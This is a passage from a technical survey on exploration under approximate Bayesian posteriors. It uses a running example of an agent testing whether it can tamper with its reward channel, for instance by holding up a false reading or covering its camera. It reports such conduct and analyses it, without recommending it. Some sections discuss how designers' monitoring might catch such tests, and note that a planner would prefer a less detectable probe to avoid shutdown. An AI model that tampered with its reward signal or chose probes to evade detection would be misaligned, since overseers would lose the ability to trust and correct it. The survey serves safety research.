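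The extra lever corresponds to an action that gives information about a reward channel but earns nothing. Suppose the agent knows that one of ten cables carries its reward, but not which one. Feeding a false signal into the right cable earns 1, and feeding it into any other earns nothing. Work earns 0.6, and reading the wiring diagram earns nothing but shows which cable is right. Thompson sampling and optimism try one cable after another and make 4.5 mistakes on average. Information-directed sampling reads the diagram with probability 2/3 on each step and works the rest of the time, so it loses about 1.2 points before it tampers successfully. A pure knowledge-seeker reads the diagram at once, and so does an agent that looks one step ahead and receives a bonus of 0.2 per bit of information gained.

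The advantage grows with the number of possibilities. In a problem equivalent to one Russo and Van Roy describe, the agent can split the false signal evenly among several cables and earns the share that goes into the right one. Thompson sampling and optimism try one cable at a time, because under every hypothesis the best act is to send the whole signal through a single cable. Information-directed sampling splits the signal among half the remaining cables, checks whether it earns anything, and repeats. It finds the right cable out of 1,024 in ten steps, while the other two rules may need more than a thousand.

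Designers who watch for false signals in the wrong cables would see many attempts from a Thompson sampling agent and perhaps none from an agent that reads the diagram first. But information-directed sampling doesn't favor probes that are harder to detect. In the original worked example, readings of 0.5 and 1 give it the same information, and the 1 has slightly lower expected regret on the current step. If the designers would switch the agent off for showing a 1 but would overlook a 0.5, a Bayes-optimal planner with 1,000 steps left would start with the 0.5, while information-directed sampling would still choose the 1.

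## Theory with approximate posteriors: which errors hide the test and which invite it

An agent with an approximate posterior may act on the wrong probability for the signal hypothesis, even when the approximation looks accurate by the usual measures. In the worked example, a Thompson sampling agent with an exact posterior and *p* = 0.01 waits 100 steps on average before it runs the tampering test. A small error in the posterior can cut that wait to 10 steps, while a smaller error of a different kind can stop the agent from ever running the test.

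### Two directions of error

The usual measure is Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares two distributions but gives a different answer depending on which comes first. Suppose the exact posterior gives the signal hypothesis a probability *p* and the approximate posterior gives it *q*. One direction is the mode-seeking error,

*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)),

and the other is the mass-covering error,

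*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

Both are 0 when *q* equals *p*. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

The mode-seeking error weights each hypothesis by its probability in the approximation. Dropping an unlikely hypothesis therefore adds little error, but giving any probability to a hypothesis that the exact posterior rules out makes the error infinite. The mass-covering error weights each hypothesis by its exact posterior probability. It becomes infinite if the approximation gives zero probability to a hypothesis that the exact posterior does not rule out, but it stays small if the approximation only overestimates the probability of an unlikely hypothesis.

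Both belong to a larger family called alpha-divergences. If *P* is the exact posterior and *Q* the approximation, the alpha-divergence is

(1 − Σ *P*^α *Q*^(1−α)) / (α(1 − α)),

where the sum runs over the hypotheses. It approaches the mode-seeking error as α approaches 0 and the mass-covering error as α approaches 1. Variational inference, a common way to approximate a posterior, usually minimizes the mode-seeking error.

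*Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) proves that Thompson sampling can fail even if the α-divergence always stays below a small constant, whatever the value of α. The approximation can make the agent explore too much when α is above 0 and too little when α is below 1, so either can happen between 0 and 1. In each case regret may grow in proportion to time, which means that the agent never stops losing reward.

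### Errors that hide the test

The proof for too little exploration uses two levers, and the first is better. The approximation deletes every hypothesis under which the first lever is better and rescales the rest. If the exact posterior gives probability *z* to the second lever being better, the deletion produces a mode-seeking error of ln(1/*z*). If pulling the second lever also reveals nothing about which lever is better, *z* never changes, the error never grows, and the agent pulls the second lever forever.

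The worked example has the same structure. Tampering corresponds to the first lever and honest work to the second, and *z* is 0.99. If the agent drops the signal hypothesis, the mode-seeking error is ln(1/0.99), or 0.010 nats, and the agent never tests. Ordinary work leaves *p* at 0.01, so the error is still 0.010 nats after ten million steps. If the signal hypothesis is true, the agent loses 0.4 points on each step.

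The result would be different if work were informative. Suppose the signal hypothesis is true and each day of work multiplies its odds against the world-state hypothesis by 1.1. After 25 days, the exact *p* would be above 0.095, and leaving out the signal hypothesis would produce an error of more than 0.1 nats. An approximation with an error limit of 0.1 nats would then have to include the hypothesis again.

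An agent can predict the results of its own actions perfectly and still wrongly skip the test of its reward channel. *Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* (2026) shows that the regret of approximate Thompson sampling depends on two errors, one about the action the agent chose and one about the best action. The error about the best action averages out over many draws if the posterior is exact, but it may not if the posterior is approximate. The agent that has dropped the signal hypothesis knows exactly how much reward it gets from work, so its whole loss comes from a wrong prediction about a test it never runs.

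Mode-seeking errors don't always protect the reward channel, because they tend to remove the less probable hypothesis. If *p* were 0.6, that would be the world-state hypothesis, and the agent would then hold up a false reading on its first step.

### Errors that invite the test

Suppose the approximation raises the probability of the signal hypothesis from 0.01 to 0.1. The mass-covering error is 0.071 nats. Thompson sampling becomes ten times as likely to test on each step, and its average wait falls to 10 steps.

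If a failed test does no lasting harm, the mistake slightly helps the agent. With 1,000 steps left, it earns 603.4 points in expectation instead of 603.0, because it finds out sooner whether tampering works. If a failed test always leads to shutdown and the world-state hypothesis is true, the agent earns about 5 points before the designers switch it off, compared with about 59 under the exact posterior and 600 for working throughout.

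To prove that a small error can cause too much exploration, Phan and colleagues divide the probability of the better lever by a number *r* slightly above 1 and give the rest to the inferior one. The mass-covering error is at most ln *r*, and the agent picks the inferior lever at least a fraction 1 − 1/*r* of the time. An error of 0.01 nats is enough to make the agent pick the inferior lever about 1 percent of the time. More evidence doesn't help, because the approximation can repeat the same mistake on every step.

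This kind of error can make an agent repeat a failed test. After a false reading earns 0, the exact posterior gives the signal hypothesis zero probability. An approximation that still gives it 0.01 has a mass-covering error of only 0.010 nats, yet the agent will produce another false reading about once every hundred steps for as long as it runs. A limit on the mode-seeking error would rule out this approximation, because its mode-seeking error is infinite.

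*On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms* (Mazumdar, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2020) shows how quickly such errors need to shrink. In its example, one lever gives an average reward of 1 and the other gives 0, but the approximate posterior keeps a small probability that the worse lever gives 2. If that probability shrinks as 1/*n*^a after *n* observations, regret over *T* steps grows at least as fast as *T*^(1−a). Regret grows only logarithmically if the error shrinks about as fast as 1/*n*.

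After refuting the signal hypothesis, an agent would repeat the test about 10,000 times over a million steps if the probability it still gave that hypothesis stayed at 0.01. It would repeat the test about 2,000 times if that probability were 1/√*t* at step *t*, and about 14 times if it were 1/*t*.

Mazumdar and colleagues also built a sampler that achieves logarithmic regret with fixed computation per step. It starts from its previous draw and takes a few small steps toward more probable hypotheses, adding random noise to each step. Their proof assumes that the posterior has a single peak. The world-state and signal hypotheses could easily form two peaks with little probability between them, and a sampler that started at the world-state peak might stay there for a very long time. An agent using it would then behave almost as if it had dropped the signal hypothesis. *Isoperimetry is All We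 Need* (2024) proves regret bounds for samplers of this type in reinforcement learning under a broader condition, and notes that approximate samplers generally have no such guarantee.

### Limits on both errors

If a limit on either error alone is too weak, designers could limit both. Huang, Lam and colleagues (2022) did this in *Generalized Bayesian Upper Confidence Bound with Approximate Inference for Bandit Problems*, for an optimistic agent that ranks each lever by a high percentile of its approximate posterior. They proved that regret then grows roughly as the square root of time, even if the limit is large. They also had to make the agent less optimistic, using the top 1/√*t* of the distribution at step *t* instead of the standard 1/*t*, because approximation errors distort the extreme percentiles most.

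Huang, Lam and Zhang (2024), in *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits*, extended this to Thompson sampling and to levers that share features. If one divergence with α above 1 and another with α below 0 are both limited, regret grows at the same rate as with an exact posterior, but the constants can be much worse. For a bell-curve posterior, their formula starts from a 16 percent chance of a sufficiently optimistic draw, but guarantees only 0.8 percent if the divergence at α = 2 can be as large as 1.

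In the worked example, limiting both errors to 0.1 nats still allows the approximate probability of the signal hypothesis to be anywhere from about 0.00000017 to 0.08. These limits keep the agent from ruling out the hypothesis, but under Thompson sampling the agent's average wait before acting on the hypothesis can be anywhere from 12 steps to six million.

### Too much or too little confidence

Some approximations keep every hypothesis but make the agent too confident or not confident enough. One that makes it overconfident might square the posterior odds. In the worked example, odds of 99 to 1 against the signal hypothesis would become 9,801 to 1, and the average wait would rise to about 9,800 steps. One that makes it underconfident might take their square root, which gives odds of about 10 to 1 and an average wait of 11 steps.

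The mode-seeking error is a poor guide to whether an agent will ever test its reward channel. Squaring the odds produces an error of 0.0095 nats, almost the same as dropping the signal hypothesis. But an agent with squared odds will test if it runs for long enough, while an agent that has dropped the hypothesis won't.

Designers sometimes flatten a posterior on purpose so that the agent explores enough. Mazumdar and colleagues do this by raising the whole posterior to a power. In their theorem, that power is at most 1/8 when a single number describes each lever. At a power of 1/8, odds of 99 to 1 would fall to 1.8 to 1, and Thompson sampling would run the tampering test on 36 percent of steps until the agent knew the answer.

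Other methods flatten only the effect of the data. *Generalized Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling using Fractional Posteriors* (2023) does this by raising the likelihood, the probability of the data under each hypothesis, to a power between 0 and 1. *Frequentist Regret Analysis of Gaussian Process Thompson Sampling via Fractional Posteriors* (2026) applies the same idea to Gaussian processes, a flexible family of models for unknown functions. In the worked example, flattening the likelihood would make no difference before the test, because work never changes the odds. Flattening makes the agent more likely to test only if it also flattens the prior.

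### Ensembles

An agent can also approximate a posterior with a small collection of models. *Ensemble Sampling* (2017) proposed a version of Thompson sampling that trains each model from its own random starting point on its own noisy copy of the data. On each step, the agent picks one model at random and takes the best action under that model. The models' predictions should differ where the data are inconclusive, and the agent explores because it keeps switching between models.

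Suppose the agent in the worked example draws ten hypotheses from its exact posterior at the start and keeps them. The draw misses the signal hypothesis with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 90 percent, and an agent without that hypothesis never tests. About 9 percent of agents have exactly one copy. These agents have a one in ten chance of testing on each step, so 65 percent of them test within ten steps.

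Averaged over many ensemble agents, the chance of a test on the first step is 1 percent, the same as with an exact posterior. But after 1,000 steps, nearly every agent with an exact posterior has run the test, while 90 percent of the ensemble agents never will. Designers who watched one ensemble agent leave its camera alone would therefore learn little about whether another agent, trained the same way with a different random seed, would do the same.

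A larger ensemble is less likely to miss the hypothesis. To have a 99 percent chance of including it, an ensemble needs 459 members when *p* is 0.01 and about 4.6 million when *p* is one in a million.

Most research on how large an ensemble must be concerns linear bandits, where *d* numbers describe each action and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling*, list the main results and report that the proof in the 2017 paper is incorrect. *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling* (2022) gave a regret bound comparable to Thompson sampling's, but only for ensembles that grow in proportion to the number of steps *T*. *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (2023) reduced the size to about *d* log *T*, with a regret bound *d* times worse than Thompson sampling's. Janz and colleagues removed that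 extra factor of *d* without enlarging the ensemble.

*Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (Hwang and Oh, 2026) reduced the ensemble size further, to about *d* log *d* + *d* log log *T*, by redrawing the random part of every model whenever the agent's data have changed substantially. In a simulation with *d* = 30 and 10,000 steps, this method used 178 models and had about the same regret as the older method with 553. Both sizes leave out the constants in the proofs. With its constant, Janz and colleagues' theorem would require about 1.1 million models for the same problem.

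An ensemble can also be so small that it never recovers. Janz and colleagues prove that on some problems with *d*-dimensional actions, an agent with *d*/2 models or fewer has at least an even chance of losing at least a quarter of a point per step forever. In their example, the agent can act in any direction. Each model starts with a random direction, and every later action is a combination of those starting directions. With one model in two dimensions, the agent acts only along a single line, so it never learns what lies off that line.

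Redrawing the models can add a missing hypothesis, provided that the agent draws from a posterior that still contains it. With the settings in Hwang and Oh's theorem, an agent that repeated the same action would redraw three times in its first 1,000 steps. On that schedule, the chance that the ten-member agent never held the signal hypothesis in those steps would fall from 90 percent to 67 percent. Later redraws would be further apart, because each takes about twice as much data as the one before.

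### How each rule responds

The same approximation affects some exploration rules much more than others. The table assumes that the exact *p* is 0.01 and that the agent treats its approximate posterior as exact. An ensemble in which no member holds the signal hypothesis corresponds to the row with probability 0, and one in which one member in ten holds it corresponds to the row with probability 0.1.

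| Approximation | Probability of signal hypothesis | Steps left for a Bayes-optimal planner to test | Average wait, Thompson sampling | Optimism, δ = 0.05 | Information gain of a test (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact) | 0.01 | 149 or more | 100 steps | never tests | 0.081 |
| Signal hypothesis dropped | 0 | never tests | never tests | never tests | 0 |
| Signal hypothesis overrated | 0.1 | 14 or more | 10 steps | tests at once | 0.47 |
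| Odds squared | 0.0001 | 14,702 or more | 9,802 steps | never tests | 0.0015 |
| Square root of odds | 0.091 | 15 or more | 11 steps | tests at once | 0.44 |

Errors in the approximate posterior change how often Thompson sampling tests only gradually, because its chance of testing on each step equals the approximate probability. A planner switches abruptly between testing and not testing. With 1,000 steps left, it still tests at once if the approximation overestimates the probability of the signal hypothesis, but it never tests if the approximation squares the odds.

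An optimistic agent changes its behavior abruptly when a hypothesis's probability crosses the cutoff δ, so a small error can reverse what the agent does. If the signal hypothesis has probability 0.01 and δ is 0.05, a mass-covering error of 0.025 nats is enough to raise that probability past the cutoff and make the agent test. If δ is 0.001 instead, the agent would test at once, but a mode-seeking error of 0.007 nats could lower the probability below the cutoff and stop it.

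Agents that seek information are the most affected when the approximation drops the signal hypothesis. The expected information gain is then 0, so a bonus for information adds nothing, however large it is. BayesExp would never start exploring, because its threshold falls but never reaches 0. Information-directed sampling would stop testing too. If the approximation instead raises the hypothesis's probability to 0.1, the expected information gain grows almost sixfold.

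### Forced exploration

Phan and colleagues found a simple repair for approximations with a limited divergence at α ≤ 0. The agent occasionally chooses an action uniformly at random. These random steps must become rarer so that they lose little reward, but slowly enough that the agent never stops taking them. A probability of 1/*t* at step *t* meets both conditions.

The repair works because random steps let the exact posterior settle on the best lever. An approximation that then kept much probability elsewhere would have a very large mode-seeking error, so even a very loose limit on that error forces the approximation to settle on the same lever. The repair fails when α is above 0, because the approximation can then keep the agent choosing the wrong lever even after the exact posterior has settled.

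The agent that has dropped the signal hypothesis may still run the tampering test when it takes a random step. If its only actions are work and the false reading, it has a 94 percent chance of running the test by step 100, compared with 63 percent for exact Thompson sampling. Designers who added random steps to make up for a poor approximation could therefore make the agent more likely to run the test than it would be with an exact posterior.

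The guarantee is weaker in practice when the agent has more actions. If it has ten and only one is the test, the chance that it has run the test through a random step is 41 percent by step 100 and 53 percent by step 1,000. It would need about 5 × 10¹⁹ steps to reach 99 percent.

An agent is much less likely to run a test by accident if the test takes several steps. With ten actions to choose from, six random choices match a given six-step sequence once in a million tries, and an agent that explores with probability 1/*t* at step *t* hardly ever takes six random steps in a row. If it would never take any of the six actions except at random, the chance that it ever completes the sequence is less than one in 600 million. This doesn't contradict Phan and colleagues' theorem, which is about levers that the agent can pull in one step.

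An agent can carry out all six steps on purpose if it has kept the signal hypothesis and keeps each draw for a whole horizon. Dropping the hypothesis may therefore only delay a simple test, such as holding up a sheet of paper, but it almost rules out a long one.

### Low probability and no probability

An agent can recover from giving the signal hypothesis too low a probability, as long as the probability isn't zero. Suppose it starts at one in a million, and objects sometimes fall in front of the camera and raise the reward. If each accident multiplies the odds of the signal hypothesis by ten, six accidents bring the odds to about even, without the agent running a test of its own. If the probability starts at zero, Bayes' rule keeps it there however many accidents occur.

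What an agent can learn from an accident after dropping a hypothesis also depends on whether it keeps the exact posterior or only an approximation. Phan and colleagues assume that the exact posterior exists in the background and that the agent approximates it anew on every step. A single false reading that earned 1 would then move the exact probability to 1, and any approximation with a limited mode-seeking error would have to follow. But many agents can store only the approximation and update that instead, so the hypothesis stays lost unless the designers or later training restore it.

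In other cases the agent never had the hypothesis. A program whose models can describe only the positions of chess pieces can't express the idea that reward comes from a camera, so even its exact posterior gives that idea no probability. The approximation can match this posterior, making the Kullback-Leibler divergence 0 in both directions, and more computing power would not help. Huang, Lam and Zhang's theorem assumes that the approximation keeps everything in the exact posterior, but meeting that assumption would not add the missing hypothesis. Cohen's rational chess player is different because it could express the idea but would find it too complicated to take seriously.

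An agent that lacks the signal hypothesis won't plan a test of it, but it may still interfere with the reward channel. Suppose the agent can't represent camera readings but can represent white objects near the box. If a sheet of paper with a 1 on it blows in front of the camera, the agent may conclude that such objects produce reward. It would then hold paper in front of the camera whenever it could, because of a belief its designers hadn't thought to check for.

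## Simulations of exploration with approximate inference and limited planning

The theorems about approximate posteriors describe the worst that an approximation of a given accuracy can do. Simulations show how particular approximations behave and what happens when an agent can plan only a few steps ahead. In almost all of them, the number the agent receives is its reward by definition, so the agent has no reason to doubt its reward channel. But the simulations still show whether an agent will try an option that looks poor but is better than it expects. A tampering test is such an option when the signal hypothesis is true and the agent thinks it unlikely.

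### Two levers and a misleading prior

Phan and colleagues simulated two levers with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The agent started with a misleading prior, expecting a reward of 0.1 from the first lever and 0.9 from the second, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each. It used Thompson sampling for 100 steps, and the researchers repeated the simulation 1,000 times.

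The simulations compared an agent that had the exact posterior with two others. One multiplied the spread of the posterior by 4.5 before each draw, a mass-covering error of about 2 nats. The other multiplied it by 0.3, a mode-seeking error of about 1.5 nats. Both lost more reward than the exact agent. The agent with the narrow posterior mostly pulled the second lever, the worse one. The agent with the wide posterior gathered enough evidence to identify the better lever but kept pulling the worse one too often.

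A rough calculation shows why agents with the narrow posterior got stuck. After a few pulls, the agent has learned that the second lever gives a reward of about 0.5, but it still expects only 0.1 from the first. With the exact posterior, a draw for the first lever exceeds 0.5 about 21 percent of the time, so the agent tries that lever within five steps on average. With the narrow posterior, this happens about 0.4 percent of the time, so the average wait is about 260 steps. Roughly two thirds of these agents would reach step 100 without trying the better lever. A single pull would usually have been enough to change their behavior, because a reward of 0.6 raises the estimate for the first lever from 0.1 to 0.53.

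With the wide posterior, the agent would still choose the worse lever almost 30 percent of the time after 50 pulls of each lever, compared with less than 1 percent for an exact agent.

The first lever is like the tampering test, and the second is like honest work. With the narrow posterior, the agent still considers it possible that the first lever is better, but the simulation ends before it finds out. An agent with a reward channel could take even longer to run the tampering test. The simulated agent learned that the second lever gave less reward than it had expected, which made the first look better by comparison, but in the worked example honest work never gives less reward than the agent expects.

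### Bad data and bad draws

An approximate posterior can lead an agent to collect uninformative data, or to choose badly even when the data are good. Phan and colleagues separated these two effects by using one method to choose the actions and another to collect the data.

When the narrow posterior was fitted to data from exact Thompson sampling, its regret fell sharply, but the wide posterior did about as badly as before with such data. Exact Thompson sampling did as well as usual with data collected using the wide posterior. So the narrow posterior's regret came mainly from bad data, and the wide posterior's came mainly from bad draws.

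This suggests that a narrow posterior would protect a reward channel only as long as all the agent's data came from its own choices. For example, designers might train many copies of an agent on their shared experience. If something fell in front of one copy's camera and raised its reward, all the copies could learn that blocking the camera raises reward, even though none of them would have tested this.

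Random steps also helped only the agents that explored too little. An agent that chooses a lever at random with probability 1/*t* on step *t* takes about five random steps in 100. This lowered regret for the narrow posterior and for an ensemble of two models, but didn't help the wide posterior. The small ensemble, like the narrow posterior, explored too little. If each of its models starts with its own draw from the prior, there is about a 62 percent chance that neither model's estimate for the first lever is above 0.5.

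Phan and colleagues then simulated 50 levers with related average rewards for 3,000 steps. They tested an ensemble of five models and mean-field variational inference, which approximates the posterior by treating the levers as unrelated. Taking about 250 random steps, or five per lever, lowered regret for both methods.

An agent that uses mean-field inference explores too little because it becomes too sure about related levers it has hardly tried. The method gives each lever only the uncertainty that would remain if the agent already knew the averages of all the others. For two levers with a correlation of 0.9, this reduces the standard deviation of each to 44 percent of its true value.

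### Searching a maze

Aslanides and colleagues used the software AIXIjs to simulate AIXI-like agents in a maze on a 10-by-10 grid. One tile held a dispenser that gave 100 points with probability 0.75 on each step the agent stood there. The agent lost 1 point for walking over an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. It could sense walls next to it, but an empty tile and a dispenser looked the same, so it could find the dispenser only by standing on it and receiving a reward.

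The agents couldn't consider every possible future, so at each step the planner simulated 600, each six steps long, and concentrated on the more promising ones. The researchers ran each agent 50 times.

The simulations also used two models of the maze. In the joint model, the agent knew the layout and knew that there was exactly one dispenser, but not where it was. Once it found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn. In the factorized model, the agent had separate beliefs about each tile, which could be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap, so it learned nothing about the other tiles when it found a dispenser on one.

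*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), the thesis on which the paper draws, reports how much of the maze was explored in 200 steps by agents that do not seek reward. The table gives averages, with standard deviations in parentheses.

| What the agent seeks | Joint model | Factorized model |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 77.2% (20.6) | 98.8% (0.9) |
| Surprise, measured by −ξ | 66.2% (27.4) | 86.9% (7.8) |
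| Surprise, measured by −log ξ | 65.9% (29.6) | 72.7% (10.0) |

With the joint model, the agent that sought information had nothing left to learn once it found the dispenser, so it wandered at random. How much it explored depended on how soon it found the dispenser, which explains the large variation between runs. With the factorized model, it kept visiting new tiles. The agents that sought surprise stayed at the dispenser under the joint model, because its irregular payouts were the only thing they couldn't predict.

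An agent could explore its reward channel for longer for the same reason. Suppose it knows ten ways to alter its signal and assigns a probability of about 1 percent to at least one of them working. If it believes that either all ten work or none do, a Thompson sampling agent runs its first test after about 100 steps on average, and a failure shows it that none of them work. If it treats them as independent, with a probability of 0.1 percent each, the first test comes just as soon, but a failure doesn't change its beliefs about the other nine. If none of them work, the agent runs ten tests instead of one, over about 2,900 steps. When each test carries a risk of shutdown, the extra tests make the total risk much larger.

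But the maze experiment doesn't isolate the effect of assuming independence, because the agent with the factorized model had a different prior as well as a different way of storing its beliefs. It was also uncertain about the layout, the number of dispensers and how often they gave rewards, so it had more to learn.

In the 50-lever simulation, which kept the prior the same, assuming independence reduced exploration. This is compatible with the maze result, where the agent began with broad beliefs about each tile and failed to carry over what it learned from one tile to another. In the lever problem, mean-field inference replaced a joint posterior with separate beliefs that were too narrow. Assuming independence could therefore either prolong tests of a reward channel or prevent them, depending on how the designers fit the separate beliefs.

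The simulation results are less reliable on how much reward the planner earned with each model. Aslanides and colleagues reported that the Bayesian planner earned significantly more with the factorized model, but Aslanides's thesis reported that it earned considerably less. In both reports, it explored more with that model. In another puzzling result from the thesis, the surprise-seeking agents earned more reward than the planner that was trying to earn it. The surprise-seeking agents had a reason to stay at the dispenser, but Aslanides expected the planner to do at least as well and could not rule out a bug. The result is possible in principle because a six-step planner isn't fully Bayes-optimal, but it is a reason not to rely on small differences in reward.

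### Agents that got stuck

Thompson sampling did worse than the Bayesian planner in the maze, although it is asymptotically optimal and the planner is not. In 50 runs, Thompson sampling never found the dispenser before step 50. Aslanides and colleagues give two reasons.

First, the agent kept each hypothesis for too long. Every hypothesis in the joint model placed the dispenser on a particular tile, so the agent walked to that tile and waited there until its next draw. If a tile holds the dispenser, the chance of getting nothing in four steps is only 0.4 percent, so most of a longer wait was wasted. Second, the agent often drew a hypothesis that placed the dispenser more than six steps away. This was beyond the planner's horizon, so the agent did nothing useful until it drew again.

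A longer planning horizon would help with the second problem but make the first worse, because the agent kept each draw for one horizon. Thompson sampling did better when the agents had equal computing time instead of equal numbers of simulated futures, because it plans with one hypothesis at a time, which is faster than planning with all of them. With a horizon of ten steps and 100 milliseconds per decision, the gap between the two agents narrowed but did not close.

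The same limit could stop a Thompson sampling agent from running a long tampering test. In the earlier example, an agent that kept its draws could carry out a ten-step plan to cover its camera. If its planner looked only six steps ahead, it could draw the signal hypothesis and still see no reason to start. Random actions wouldn't be a good substitute. In the maze, a simpler learning algorithm that chose 5 percent of its actions at random rarely found the dispenser.

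Aslanides also tested an agent that acted on the simplest hypothesis it hadn't completely ruled out. When the dispenser always gave a reward, this agent did much better than the Bayesian planner, because it searched the tiles near the start first and the dispenser was close by. When the dispenser gave a reward 75 percent of the time, the agent stood on the first tile for the whole simulation, because no number of failures could completely rule out a dispenser there. Even after 200 steps without a reward, the chance of a real dispenser failing that many times in a row was about 1 in 10¹²⁰, which is still above zero. An agent like this would never test its reward channel in the worked example, because the world-state hypothesis is simpler and nothing the agent observes while working contradicts it.

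Another agent stayed in its starting corner for the whole simulation because of a dogmatic prior. It believed that the tiles next to it were very probably traps, where it would lose 5 points per step forever, while waiting in the corner lost it only 1 point per step. The maze contained no traps, but the agent could have learned this only by moving. The prior is a milder version of Leike and Hutter's hell hypothesis, and it kept the agent from exploring even though the penalty for a trap was only five times the penalty for waiting.

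### How far the planner looks ahead

A simpler task separated the effects of planning from those of uncertainty. Aslanides gave an agent a choice between an action that earned 4 points immediately and one that earned 1,000 points, but only once the agent had chosen it six times in a row. The agent knew these rules in advance but still needed a horizon of at least six steps to find the better plan. With a shorter horizon, it took 4 points per step instead of averaging about 167. Even with a long enough horizon, it sometimes missed the large reward if the planner divided its simulations among too many short plans.

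In the worked example, a planner with a horizon *H* of six steps tests only when *p* is above 0.2. An agent that gives the signal hypothesis a probability of 0.01 and always looks six steps ahead will therefore never test, even if it operates for a million steps.

A short horizon discourages tampering more when tampering requires preparation. Suppose the agent is certain that tampering works but must first spend *s* steps preparing, during which it earns nothing. Over its horizon, it would earn *H* − *s* by tampering and 0.6*H* by working, so it tampers only if *s* is less than 0.4*H*. A planner with a six-step horizon would refuse to spend three steps preparing, even for permanent control of its reward, while one with a 100-step horizon would spend up to 39.

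A short planning horizon gives weaker protection with Thompson sampling agents and optimists, which are as ready to run a one-step test as they would be with a long horizon. It stops them only when the payoff lies beyond the horizon.

The planning horizon also matters less when every step gives the agent a small clue. Aslanides found that in many of the mazes a planner could do well by looking only two steps ahead, since some nearby tile was usually worth checking. The planner did worse in a maze whose dispenser always gave a reward, even though each visit to a tile showed for certain whether the dispenser was there. Aslanides and colleagues explain that the agent quickly ruled out so many tiles that few of the remaining possible locations were within its horizon. A tampering test with no intermediate clues is more like the six-step task than like most of the mazes.

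### Neural networks and rewards nobody has seen

Agents that use neural networks can't keep a list of hypotheses, so designers have to build an approximate measure of uncertainty into the networks. A common approach starts with deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the total future reward from each action. To imitate Thompson sampling, the agent draws one plausible network and acts on its estimates for a while.

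*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (Vashishtha, 2026) compares several of these methods on a task called DeepSea. In the 20-step version, the agent has to make 20 correct choices in a row to receive a reward of 1. Each correct step carries a small penalty, and a single mistake puts the reward out of reach until the next attempt. An agent that acted at random would need about a million attempts to reach the reward.

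| Method | Runs solved | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Single network with imagined experience | 10 of 10 | 602 |
| Ensemble of 20 networks with randomized priors | solved | 5,210 |
| Single network, reweighted past experience only | 0 of 10 | — |
| Bayesian uncertainty in the last layer only | 0 of 10 | — |
| Standard deep Q-learning | 0 of 10 | — |

Each run lasted 10,000 attempts. In the ensemble with randomized priors, each network's estimate includes the output of a second, fixed random network, which keeps the networks' estimates different where the agent has no data. Vashishtha's own method adds imagined experiences, with random rewards between 0 and 1, to the agent's real ones. Without them, the agent could only reweight its past experiences, and because none of those included the reward, nothing made the agent expect one.

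DeepSea resembles a long tampering test because the agent gains nothing until it completes the whole sequence. The results suggest that an agent will attempt such a test only if its approximate posterior still allows for high rewards in situations it has never seen. But even the fastest method needed hundreds of attempts, and the task let the agent start again after each one. Designers might notice an agent's failed attempts to tamper and shut it down long before it succeeded.

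Vashishtha also describes a problem called prior swamping, in which ordinary experience can crowd out the prior. In the mathematical model behind the method, the prior's average share of the posterior after *n* experiences is (α + 1)/(α + 1 + *n*), where α sets the prior's initial strength. With α = 3, the value used for DeepSea, the share falls to 0.4 percent after 1,000 experiences, even if they were all uneventful. To prevent this, Vashishtha weights each experience by how much it surprises the agent.

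Prior swamping could keep a tampering test from appearing in a simulation. If an agent expected tampering to increase its reward only because of its prior, and the prior lost weight with every step, 1,000 steps of work would reduce that belief's influence about 250-fold without providing any evidence against it. Counting only surprising experiences would largely preserve the belief's influence, because predictable work would hardly add to the count.

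The content of the prior also matters. Vashishtha notes that an agent with a pessimistic prior about rewards may never visit the places that would prove it wrong, like the agent that stayed in its corner. The successful prior was optimistic. It assigned positive rewards everywhere, although almost every real step in DeepSea gave zero or slightly negative reward. An agent with a similar prior might expect an unusually high reward from covering its camera simply because it had never done so.

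A separate experiment directly measured uncertainty in unfamiliar situations. Vashishtha trained models on 300 points arranged in a ring, with no data in the center, and measured how much ten versions of each model disagreed, in nats.

| Method | Disagreement in the hole | Disagreement on the ring |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined experience | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| Ensemble with randomized priors | 0.54 | 0.14 |
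| Dropout (switching off random parts of a network) | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Plain ensemble | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Variational inference | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Variational inference was slightly more confident in the hole, where it had no data, than on the ring, where it did. An agent that has never tampered similarly has no data on the effects of a covered camera. If it used this kind of approximation, it might be confident about the result of a test it had never run. The high figure for imagined experience doesn't prove that the method was accurate, because Vashishtha deliberately included widely scattered values in the hole and had no exact posterior for comparison.

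### When a worse posterior earns more reward

Designers might not keep the most accurate posterior even if they could compute it. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) tested Bayesian deep Q-learning on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. They sharpened the posterior by raising it to the power 1/*T*, where a "temperature" *T* of 1 leaves it unchanged and a *T* of 0 keeps only the best guess. Although *T* = 1 should work best in theory, the agent earned more reward at lower temperatures, even in the game they had used to tune it at *T* = 1.

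An ensemble of ten best guesses also solved DeepSea more often than ten samples from the posterior did, even though underestimating uncertainty should do the most harm there. This is compatible with Vashishtha's finding that an agent fails without a suitable prior, because that agent had one network and 10,000 attempts, whereas the ensemble had ten networks and 200,000 attempts.

van der Vaart and colleagues trace much of the problem to inaccurate assumptions behind the posterior. Designers usually assume a bell curve for the network's weights, but trained networks contain more extreme weights than a bell curve allows. A prior with heavier tails improved results at *T* = 1, and one based on networks trained for other tasks almost closed the gap in three games. The usual assumption about prediction errors was also wrong in every environment they checked. Correcting it reversed the advantage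 of the sharpened posterior in most of the games, but all of those agents earned less than the ones with only an improved prior.

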